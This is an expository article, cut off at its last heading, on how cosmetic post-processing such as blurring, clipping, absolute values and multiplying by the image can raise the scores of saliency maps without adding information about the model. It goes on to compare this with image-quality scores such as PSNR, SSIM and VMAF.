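# Cosmetic post-processing of model explanations: when scores rise and insight does not

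## Explanation maps and the scores used to judge them

An explanation map is an array of numbers, one for each element of a neural network's input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a sentence. Each number represents how much that element mattered to a particular output. Authors also call it a saliency map, attribution map or sensitivity map, and usually print it as a heat map that is brighter where the numbers are higher. People hope such explanations will help them debug models and expose bias learned in training, among other things (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*).

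The correct map for a large network is unknown, so researchers compare methods by numerical scores, of which there are hundreds. They usually apply some image processing to the raw map before scoring and printing it, and this can change the score as well as the picture.

### What a classifier gives out

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. An image classifier is a function that turns such a list into one score per class. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early paper on explanation maps, used a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, so the network produced 1,000 scores for each photograph. $S_c(x)$ denotes the score of class $c$ on image $x$. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

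A final softmax step usually turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw scores from before this step. The probability of "wolf" can rise merely because the score for "husky" fell, but the raw score for "wolf" does not depend on the score for "husky".

An explanation method takes an image and a model and returns one number per pixel. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of test sets for such methods, uses the notation $E(I, f)$, where $I$ is the image and $f$ is the classifier. The result is an explanation because the method uses $f$; a procedure that needs only $I$ is an image filter, even if its output looks like an explanation map.

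### Six ways to compute a map

The simplest method is the gradient:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

The gradient measures how fast the class score would change if a pixel's value changed slightly. Simonyan and colleagues motivate it with a linear model, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight in $w$ measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any given image it is approximately linear, with the gradient as its weights. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient. Each pixel has three colour values and so three gradients, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest magnitude.

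Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the value of the pixel itself (the symbol ⊙ means multiplication element by element):

$$x \odot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

It estimates how much the class score would drop if the pixel's value were set to zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order estimate, meaning it assumes that the score changes along a straight line as the pixel's value goes to zero. The estimate is exact in a linear model, where the score is a sum of weights times pixel values, plus a constant.

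Both methods fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. ReLU is the standard switch inside neural networks: it passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. The function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives $x$ no importance at all, although $x$ is the only thing that could have moved the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, for instance a black image:

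$$(x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients averages each pixel's gradient over all the blends between the baseline and the real image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. In the example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is one half and the difference is 2, so $x$ receives an importance of 1, which is exactly the change in the output. In general, the numbers in the map add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, a property called completeness.

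Guided Backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes the backward pass itself. A gradient travels from the output back to the pixels layer by layer. Let $R^{l+1}$ be the signal that arrives at a ReLU from above and $f^l$ the value that the ReLU had on the way forward. Then the signal that goes on downwards is

$$R^l = \mathbf{1}[f^l > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

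where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. An ordinary gradient has only the first bracket. The second throws away every negative signal, so that only positive influences survive the trip down. The pictures come out clean and sharp. They are no longer gradients of anything, though, and Springenberg and colleagues themselves call the result an "imputed version" of the gradient.

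Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed, stops higher up. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, each of which responds to some pattern at each place in the picture. Grad-CAM computes

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

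where $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over it, adds the weighted grids together, and sets negative totals to zero. The map is coarse. In the two networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used most, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so on a 224-pixel image one cell answers for 256 pixels. To get finer detail they enlarged the grid to the size of the photograph and multiplied it by the Guided Backpropagation map, a combination with the name Guided Grad-CAM.

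The last of the six, SmoothGrad, is a wrapper that fits round any of the others. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to the image, compute a map, do this $n$ times and take the average:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues had noticed that raw gradient maps look speckled, and they saw two possible reasons. The scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision, or the gradient may fluctuate at a scale too small to mean anything. They offer a small piece of evidence for the second explanation. They followed the gradient at one pixel while moving from an image to a copy with so little added noise that a person cannot tell the two apart. The network classified every image on the way correctly, yet the gradient varied widely. That makes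 the average a better summary than any single value, though they present this explanation as a conjecture and leave room for other causes. They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

SmoothGrad is easily confused with blurring because the results can look alike. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels within one finished map, whereas SmoothGrad averages the same pixel across, say, fifty maps, each of which requires a new run of the network.

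### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which people tend to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relies on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, or how well it agrees with what they would have marked themselves.

An explanation map can be faithful to a classifier and still look wrong to people. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier deliberately trained to be bad, using 20 photographs of wolves and huskies chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. This classifier labels a husky photographed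 on snow as a wolf. A faithful map of that prediction highlights the snow and not the dog, so it looks broken to most readers. A map that highlights the ears and muzzle looks right to them but misrepresents what the prediction was based on.

The faithful map is also the useful one here. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's answers, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 suggested that it might be using the snow. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's answers on altered copies of the input. Afterwards only three trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow. The group was small and nobody looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change,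 though probably not all of it.

Asking people which map is better therefore does not show which one is more faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot assess faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Improved performance by people who see the explanation does not prove that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their results would improve, although none of the explanations reflected the model's reasoning. The worst case, in their view, is a plausible but unfaithful explanation given to somebody with power, such as a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and believes that the explanation gives the model's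 reasons.

Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a thought experiment in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*. An explanation stays the same while the model behind it is replaced with one that decides differently. The explanation is as plausible as before, but it is no longer faithful. Nobody can therefore judge faithfulness from the map without also examining the model.

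Early papers on explanation maps did not always keep to this. Smilkov and colleagues, who acknowledged that they had no ground truth to measure against, judged SmoothGrad partly by "visual coherence", meaning that the highlights fall on the object of interest and not on the background. A faithful map of the snow classifier would fail that test. Selvaraju and colleagues did keep the two qualities apart, but supposed that more of one meant less of the other, since a fully faithful explanation would be a complete description of the network, which no one could read. Jacovi and Goldberg draw a milder conclusion from a similar idea. They argue that every explanation simplifies and is therefore unfaithful somewhere, so it makes sense to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and kind of input.

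How to measure faithfulness is still unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, calls it "an open validation problem" because the tests in use are indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks or models.

### From raw numbers to a published picture

A method's output usually goes through several processing steps before it appears as a heat map in a paper. To illustrate what each step does, suppose that four neighbouring pixels in a row, A to D, have raw importances of 2, −8, 12 and 4. Taking signs into account, the order from most to least important is C, D, A, B. The table shows each step applied separately to the raw numbers.

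| Step | A, B, C, D become | Ranking of the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 2, 8, 12, 4 | Changed to C, B, D, A |
| Clipping at a percentile (here the cap is 3) | 2, −8, 3, 3 | Never reversed, but C and D now tie |
| Rescaling to 0–1 | 0.5, 0, 1, 0.6 | Kept |
| Blurring (mean of a pixel and its direct neighbours) | −3, 2, 2.7, 8 | Changed to D, C, B, A |
| Upsampling (a midpoint between each pair) | 2, −3, −8, 2, 12, 8, 4 | Kept among the original four; the three new pixels take their rank from interpolation |
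| Thresholding at 15% of the maximum | 1, 0, 1, 1 | Never reversed, but A, C and D now tie |
| Multiplying by the image (brightness 1, 0.5, 0, 0.25) | 2, −4, 0, 1 | Changed to A, D, C, B |

Taking the absolute value discards the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. Pixel B, which counted most heavily against the class, moves from last place to second. Smilkov and colleagues explain that whether this is a loss depends on the data. Handwritten digits in the standard test set are always white on black, so a positive gradient always means the same thing there. In ordinary photographs, a ball may be darker or lighter than its background, so the sign can flip, and they found maps of absolute values clearer. Squaring gives the same order as taking the absolute value (4, 64, 144, 16) but also widens the gaps. Neither operation changes the ranking of a map that has no negative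 numbers.

A few pixels often have gradients so much larger than the rest that they take up most of the colour scale, and the map comes out almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues address this by clipping values at the 99th percentile. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, this makes the top 500 or so values equal. The change isn't noticeable in a picture, but the map no longer shows which pixel mattered most.

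Rescaling is the only step in the table that always keeps the full ranking. It can still mislead when the map has negative values, because it shifts zero. In the example, a pixel with no importance would get a value of 0.4 and appear medium grey.

Blurring and upsampling both fill in values from neighbouring ones. In the example, the blur reorders the pixels so that C, the strongest, ranks below its neighbour D, and B overtakes A for the same reason. Grad-CAM maps need upsampling before they can be laid over a photograph, and their typical smooth glow comes from interpolating between 196 numbers.

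Thresholding turns a map into a region. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the pixels above 15 per cent of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. Simonyan and colleagues took the pixels above the 95 per cent quantile as a sample of the object and those below the 30 per cent quantile as a sample of the background, then used a program that separates regions by colour to assign the rest. In both cases, people chose the cut-offs, which affect the resulting region.

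Multiplying by the image is the most consequential step and the hardest to classify, because it can be part of what a map means or something added for appearance. In the example, C has the highest importance but falls to zero because the pixel is black. Smilkov and colleagues describe a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, the product can never highlight the ball. They also warn that a sharp edge in the photograph can reappear in the product when the underlying map has no edge there. Yet the same multiplication is part of the definition of gradient times input and of Integrated Gradients, and in a linear model it turns a weight into a contribution.

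The order of the steps also matters. If the absolute values of the four numbers are taken before rescaling, B ends at 0.6, in second place. If the numbers are rescaled first, B ends at 0, in last place, because no negative numbers remain for the absolute value to change. Readers of a paper that reports "absolute value and rescaling" without the order can't tell whether B is the second most important pixel or the least important.

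All of these steps are model-independent transformations, meaning that a program can apply them using only the finished map and the input image. Rescaling cannot change a score that uses only the order of the pixels, but clipping can, because it can give pixels equal values and breaking those ties can change their order. Any step in the table may change a score that uses the map's values themselves.

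### The kinds of score

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, found more than 400 scores for explanations in 362 sources and merged them into 41. Most belong to a handful of families:

- Full-reference scores compare a map with a reference that the tester takes as correct, often an outline that a person drew round the object.
- Randomization tests check that the explanation changes when someone scrambles the model's weights or trains it on shuffled labels.
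- Removal scores delete, insert or mask parts of the input and record how the model's output responds.
- Stability scores, also known as robustness scores, measure how much the map changes when the input changes slightly.
- Complexity scores measure whether a map concentrates on a few elements or spreads over many.
- Axiomatic checks ask whether a method obeys a stated mathematical rule, such as completeness.
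- Known-answer tests use a model or an input built so that the correct explanation, or part of it, is known in advance.
- For language models there are scores for the features that a sparse autoencoder finds (a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activations as a few active features out of many), for example by how well a short description predicts when a feature is active.

Researchers commonly use these families of scores. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) measures faithfulness with insertion and deletion curves, a type of removal score, and describes this as common practice. The reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes at least one randomization test result, one faithfulness score and one stability score.

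Any of these scores is hard to interpret on its own. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms in 2017 because they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished three causes of a bad result: a fault in the explanation method, a fault in the model, and a side effect of how the test alters the data. Deleting pixels, for instance, may lower the network's output score simply because the network never saw images with missing pixels in training.

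Processing adds another source of doubt, for good results as much as bad ones. Suppose a researcher computes the gradient map for the husky on the snow, scores it, blurs it and scores it again, and the second score is higher. She has not rerun the network, so any information about it in the blurred map was already in the raw map, perhaps hidden by speckle. The blur may have removed enough noise for a reader to see that the classifier relies on the snow. But the score may also rise for smooth pictures in general, and would then have risen just as much for a smooth picture that contained no information about the network.

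## When a change to an explanation is only cosmetic

The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that blurring the husky map could not have added information about the model. A further test is needed to tell whether the score rose because the blur removed noise or only because it changed how the map looks.

### What processing cannot add

Let $M$, from here on, be the model, $x$ the input image, $E$ the explanation map and $T$ a transformed map that a program computes from $E$ and $x$ alone. The reader doesn't know $M$ exactly, or she would need no explanation, so $M$ is a random variable with a probability for each model that she considers possible. The conditional mutual information

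$$I(M;E\mid x) = H(M\mid x) - H(M\mid E,x)$$

measures how much the map reduces her uncertainty about the model when she already has the image. $H$ is entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, in bits. An even choice between two possibilities has an entropy of one bit.

For someone who knows $E$ and $x$, the transformed map adds nothing about $M$, because the program that made it had no other source. In symbols, $I(M;T\mid E,x)=0$. The information in both maps together can be split in two ways:

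$$I(M;E\mid x) + I(M;T\mid E,x) = I(M;T\mid x) + I(M;E\mid T,x)$$

The second term on the left is zero and no term is negative, so

$$I(M;T\mid x) \le I(M;E\mid x).$$

A score that rises from $E$ to $T$ therefore does not measure the total information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) made this argument about explanation maps in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. A later version covers transformations that use the image as well as the map, and those that add their own random noise.

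Suppose the reader knows that the prediction came from one of two networks, one that relies on snow and one that relies on the animal, and considers them equally likely. Suppose also that the map points to the right network 90 per cent of the time, whichever it is. Her uncertainty is one bit before she sees the map and $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.469$ bits afterwards, so the map gives her 0.531 bits of information. No blur, rescaling or colour scheme can increase that figure. If a blur raises the map's benchmark score from 0.4 to 0.6, the increase therefore reflects something other than information about which network made the prediction.

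The condition "given $x$" matters because some transformations use the photograph. Drawing the dog's outline on a map adds information, but that information is about the dog. The inequality also allows for equality, so a cosmetic change need not destroy information. Rescaling is reversible and loses nothing, whereas taking absolute values permanently removes the signs.

Song and colleagues examined ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a removal score. The tester deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest in each image, trains a new network on what remains, and treats lower accuracy as a sign of a better map. They tried it on two maps that contained no information about any network. One marked 30 per cent of the pixels at random, and the other marked a random rectangle of the same area. On photographs of 200 kinds of bird, the new network reached 73 per cent accuracy without the scattered pixels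 and 44 per cent without the rectangle. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so the network can make up for small gaps but not for a large hole. The rectangle therefore scores much better as an explanation, although $I(M;E\mid x)$ is zero for both maps.

Blurring a map turns speckle into patches, which brings it closer to the rectangle. Blurring, or a related filter that replaces each pixel with the largest value near it, improved the score in 74 to 78 of 81 comparisons, which included uninformative baselines. Song and colleagues first conjectured that a score could improve while information fell. The later version of their work proves this with a case in which the information drops from one bit to zero.

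Raising an explanation's score with a cosmetic change is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy. They call the law weak when raising the measure doesn't help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. If the goal is total information, any gain from a transformation that doesn't depend on the model increases only the discrepancy. Their theorems cover selecting the top scorers from a random pool of candidates, which is close to what a researcher does when she tries 20 ways of processing a map and publishes the one that scores best.

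### Readers who cannot use everything

Total information is often the wrong thing to measure. Researchers had been training small classifiers, called probes, to read parts of speech from the numbers inside BERT, an early language model, and they took success as evidence of what BERT had learned about grammar. But BERT computes those numbers from the sentence, so by the data processing inequality they contain no more information about grammar than the sentence does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this argument in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* and concluded that the field had to define more formally how easy information is to extract.

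Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer such a definition. They describe a reader by the set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that she is able to use. A rule $f$ turns an observation $X$ into probabilities for the thing $Y$ that she wants to know, and her remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under her best rule:

$$H_\mathcal{V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big], \qquad I_\mathcal{V}(X\to Y) = H_\mathcal{V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_\mathcal{V}(Y\mid X)$$

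The symbol $\varnothing$ means she has to guess without seeing $X$. For explanation maps, $X$ is the map and $Y$ is the model, or some fact about it such as whether it relies on snow. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. For a more limited reader, the data processing inequality no longer holds. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the plain text but is almost useless to a reader who can't break the code. Decrypting the message adds a great deal of usable information, but no information in the ordinary sense. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for a reader who has to learn from limited data.

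Blurring an importance map adds no information, but it can help a reader who can't do the averaging in her head find what is already there. Suppose a map of 224 by 224 pixels has an importance of 2 in a patch of 3 by 3 pixels and 0 everywhere else, with independent random noise of standard deviation 1 added to every pixel. A reader who looks for the patch by picking the brightest pixel finds it only about one time in eight, because the brightest of the roughly 50,000 background pixels usually exceeds 4. Replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 block centred on it cuts the noise to a third but leaves the importance at the centre of the patch at 2. The brightest background pixel is then about 1.4, and the reader finds the patch more than nine times in ten.

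The same blur does damage if the nine important pixels lie far apart, because each then shrinks from 2 to 0.22, below the remaining noise of 0.33. The blur assumes that important pixels lie together. It removes noise only if that is true of the network, which nobody can check from the map alone.

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, work out how much processing can help a classifier that learns from examples. An optimal classifier gains nothing. But when a classifier has to estimate each class's average from examples, with the same number for each class, they prove that, to a close approximation, a suitable processing step lowers the error rate for any finite number of examples. Their step discards some of the data's dimensions but keeps the direction in which the classes differ. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, reducing the data from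 2,000 dimensions to 1,000 in this way removed about 5 or 6 per cent of the errors. The gain is zero when there are no examples, rises to a peak, and then shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate. The gain rose and fell in the same way when a denoising network cleaned noisy photographs before they were classified, though that network had been trained on 15,000 clean pictures and so could add information from them. A person who looks at a handful of heat maps is presumably far from an optimal reader, and so can benefit from cleaning.

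### Steps that consult the model

The inequality doesn't apply to SmoothGrad, because SmoothGrad needs a new gradient from the network for every noisy copy of the image. It can also matter whether a step comes before or after the averaging. Suppose a pixel's gradient is 3 on one noisy copy and −3 on another. Squaring both and then averaging gives 9. Averaging first gives 0, and no later processing can recover the 9. Squaring the gradients before averaging therefore keeps information about the network that is lost if only the finished map is squared.

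A step that consults the model can still make a map worse for some purposes. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2025) trained networks on two separate parts of a large photograph collection and compared their maps of the same picture. The SmoothGrad maps could be considerably more alike than the raw gradient maps. But adding more noise also moved the map further from the gradient of the particular network, and their upper limit on this distance grows in proportion to the noise. They point out that users need different things from a map. A scientist who wants to know which part of the retina is related to anaemia needs a result that would survive retraining, so a better stability score is a good sign. Someone debugging one wrong answer needs a map that stays close to the network that produced that answer, and for this purpose a better stability score may be a bad sign.

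Even an ordinary blur depends on the model if someone sets its strength by querying the network. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) do this with FORGrad, a filter whose cut-off they choose to maximize a faithfulness score for each network and method. The cut-off carries little information about the network, since a choice among eight settings conveys at most three bits. But for a fair comparison, a tester who tunes the filter for real maps also has to tune it for control maps.

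### Control maps as a test

A blur that removes noise and a blur that only changes the look differ in what they do to a map with no information in it. The tester takes a control map $C$, such as random noise, an edge map or a map from a randomized network, applies the same transformation to it, and compares the two gains in score $s$:

$$D = \big[s(T(E)) - s(E)\big] - \big[s(T(C)) - s(C)\big]$$

If $D$ is near zero, the transformation raises the score regardless of what the map contains, which suggests that the change is cosmetic. If only the real map's score rises, the transformation has probably made information usable that the control lacks, which suggests denoising.

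Whether a transformation is cosmetic depends on the score used to judge it. Suppose we blur the map with the faint patch and score its smoothness by the average difference between neighbouring pixels. The blur lowers this difference from 1.13 to 0.22, but it does almost the same to a map of pure noise, so the gain is cosmetic. Now suppose a second score is how often the brightest pixel lies in the patch. The same blur raises this from one time in eight to more than nine in ten on the real map, but leaves it at about one in 5,600 on pure noise, so this gain is denoising.

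Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already used this kind of subtraction on probes. They gave every word a random label, which a probe could learn only by memorizing the words. A small neural network probe scored 97.3 per cent on real parts of speech and 92.8 per cent on the random labels, a difference of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored almost the same on parts of speech, 97.2 per cent, but only 71.2 per cent on the random labels, a difference of 26 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents this difference, called selectivity, as the answer to the worry that a probe has merely learned the task by itself.

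Pimentel and colleagues disagree with part of this. They argue that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of the total information, and that weakening it to make it selective gives a wrong estimate. But they also subtract a control. They compared BERT with an encoding that gives each word the same numbers in every sentence, and BERT yielded more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages.

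For explanation maps the control should have the same form as the real map. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* doesn't meet this condition.

The 2026 paper presenting a hand-sign classifier compares Grad-CAM with a random order of pixels. Deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order gave a deletion score of 0.081, against 0.211 for the random order (lower is better), and the paper takes this as confirmation that the network relies on the highlighted region. But Grad-CAM highlights a connected blob, while the random pixels are scattered. In the bird experiment, a difference in shape alone changed a removal score substantially, so shape may explain some of the gap here too. A Grad-CAM map from another photograph or from a randomized network would be a fairer control. *READ* (2026), which explains video classifiers, uses a somewhat fairer comparison. It scores a map of the centre of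 the frame as well as a random one, and reports how contiguous the maps are.

Some scores fail even on unprocessed explanations. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that one existing score, based on deleting the relevant pixels, did not distinguish randomly selected pixels from real explanation methods. A gain of any size on such a score has no clear meaning.

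The test has limits even with a good control. Equal gains don't prove that the reader learned nothing, since the smoothness score rose equally on both maps even though the blur was uncovering the patch. A gain only on real maps doesn't prove that she learned something about the network, either. Suppose the score measures overlap with a hand-drawn outline of the dog. A blur fills the gaps in a speckled map of the dog and raises its overlap, while blurred noise still covers the whole frame and gains nothing. $D$ is then large, but the gain is in plausibility, and the network may be relying on the snow. A second control can expose this, since an edge map that is densest on the dog would probably gain as well. Floors and ceilings also distort the comparison, because the score of a control at the bottom of the scale may not be able to change. Even a clean result doesn't show whether the raw map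 was faithful or whether people read the new one any better, and the second question can only be answered by an experiment with readers.

### Five borderline cases

Whether a blur is only cosmetic depends mainly on whether the fine speckle it removes reflects anything the network has learned. Muzellec and colleagues have evidence that much of it does not. They traced the speckle largely to max-pooling and striding, which convolutional networks use to shrink their internal grids, and found a similar pattern in an untrained network. They also used gradients to predict how a network's output changes when the image changes slightly. Gradients without the fine detail predicted this almost as well as complete ones, and better than zeros, shuffled gradients or noise. Blurring a gradient map from a network with max-pooling or striding is therefore likely to remove real noise. Grad-CAM maps are already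 smooth, and Song and colleagues found that blurring them had no consistent effect on the score.

Taking the absolute value discards the signs, but it can help a reader who doesn't need them. Suppose five pixels of the faint patch have an importance of 2 and the other four have −2. A blur alone averages them to 0.22, and the patch disappears. If the absolute value is taken before the blur, the patch averages about 2 against a background of about 0.8, and it stands out again. The reader can now see where the network was sensitive, but she can no longer tell which pixels counted for or against "wolf". It therefore matters whether the score measures how well the explanation shows sensitivity or how well it shows the direction of each pixel's effect.

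Multiplying the gradient by the image changes what the map measures, from how sensitive the output is to a pixel to how much the pixel contributed, so in a linear model a better score for contributions is justified. But the product contains no more information about the model than the gradient did, and it contains less wherever a pixel is zero. A score for recognizable shapes will rise regardless, because even random noise shows the digit when multiplied by an image of a white digit on black, so the control maps need to be multiplied by the image too.

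Edges drawn over a map come from the photograph alone, so they give a reader who has the photograph no information about the model. They are worth printing because they help her see which part of the scene lies under a highlight, but they don't justify a higher score. In some methods, however, the edges are part of the map. LIME and a related method, KernelSHAP, assign importance to whole superpixels, which are patches that a program cuts out of the image before the network is used. The network therefore determines the values in these maps, but the outlines come from the photograph. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compared the maps of trained networks with maps made after all the weights were randomized. For LIME and KernelSHAP, the two rankings of the pixels had little in common, but a measure of similarity in local edge directions stayed at about 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match.

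Averaging the maps of several methods can give more information than the best single map, because each method is applied to the network separately. The inequality limits the average to the information in all the maps together. Take the two possible networks again, and suppose that three methods each identify the right one 90 per cent of the time and make their errors independently. A majority vote is right 97.2 per cent of the time and gives the reader 0.816 bits, compared with 0.531 from a single map and 0.862 from all three side by side. Real methods often use the same gradients and so share many errors, which makes the true gain smaller. Averaging also smooths out speckle whether or not the maps are informative, so the right control is an average of the same methods on a randomized network.

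## Scores that compare an explanation with a reference

Full-reference scores, which compare an image with a reference, come from image and video engineering. Researchers in that field have documented in detail how processing can raise a picture's score without making it look better. Some scores for explanation maps work the same way, comparing the map with a person's drawing or a record of where people looked. Blurring the map can raise these scores even when it highlights the wrong place.

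### Measuring the quality of a compressed picture

A video service compresses a film before sending it, so the picture that the viewer's device rebuilds has lost some detail. A full-reference score compares the rebuilt picture with the original, whereas a no-reference score uses the rebuilt picture alone.

The simplest full-reference score is PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the brightness of pixel $i$ in the original and in the processed picture, and $N$ is the number of pixels, then

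$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

The number 255 is the highest brightness in an ordinary 8-bit picture. PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a drop of 10 dB means the squared error is ten times larger. *Measuring What the Eye Sees*, a blog post about video quality, rates 30 to 40 dB as good to fair and anything below 20 dB as unusable. It also notes that PSNR does not model human vision. Adding 10 to the brightness of every pixel gives 28.1 dB, and so does random speckle with a standard deviation of 10, although most viewers would mind the speckle far more.

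SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the two pictures patch by patch and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness of a patch, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance between the two patches. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. For a patch with mean 120 and standard deviation 20, the uniform brightening leaves SSIM at 0.997, while the speckle lowers it to about 0.89. Researchers also use SSIM to compare explanation maps in randomization tests, where it can favour noisy maps.

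PSNR and SSIM are highest when the processed picture is identical to the original, so no processing can improve the score of a perfect copy. VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion), which Netflix developed with university partners and which has become a de facto standard in the video industry, lacks this property. *Netflix VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion)*, a software guide from Moscow State University, notes that even the top score of 100 does not mean that two pictures match pixel by pixel.

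*On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations* (Li, 2020), a Netflix memo, explains that VMAF computes several features from the two pictures, then combines them into one number using a regression that Netflix trained on viewers' ratings. The main features are visual information fidelity (VIF), computed at four levels of detail, and the detail loss metric (DLM).

VIF treats the viewer's eye as a noisy channel. It divides the information about the original that gets through from the processed picture by the information that gets through from the original itself:

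$$\mathrm{VIF} = \frac{\sum_i \log_2\!\Big(1+\dfrac{g_i^2 S_i}{\sigma_{V,i}^2+\sigma_N^2}\Big)}{\sum_i \log_2\!\Big(1+\dfrac{S_i}{\sigma_N^2}\Big)}$$

$S_i$ is the strength of the detail at place $i$ in the original, $\sigma_N^2$ is the eye's noise, and $\sigma_{V,i}^2$ is the noise that the processing added. The gain $g_i$ is the factor by which the processing strengthened or weakened the detail. Compression weakens detail, so $g_i$ and VIF are normally below 1. But multiplying the whole picture by 1.5 makes every gain 1.5 and adds no noise. If the detail is ten times as strong as the eye's noise, VIF is then $\log_2 23.5 / \log_2 11 = 1.32$, which is higher than the original's score of 1.

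This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because the eye's noise comes after the processing. With a stronger signal, more of the original's information survives that noise, much as blurring a noisy map helps a reader who can't average it mentally. Moderate sharpening can therefore improve a film for its viewers. But VIF keeps rising with the gain long after the picture starts to look harsh, and Li acknowledges that VMAF tends to overrate over-enhanced pictures.

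DLM has a similar weakness. It splits the processed picture into detail that survives from the original and impairments that the processing added, and it normally caps the surviving detail at its original strength. But where the detail has grown stronger without changing direction by more than one degree, DLM treats the change as contrast enhancement and counts the extra strength in full. VMAF also used only the measure of lost detail and left out the companion measure of added impairments.

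### Raising VMAF without improving the picture

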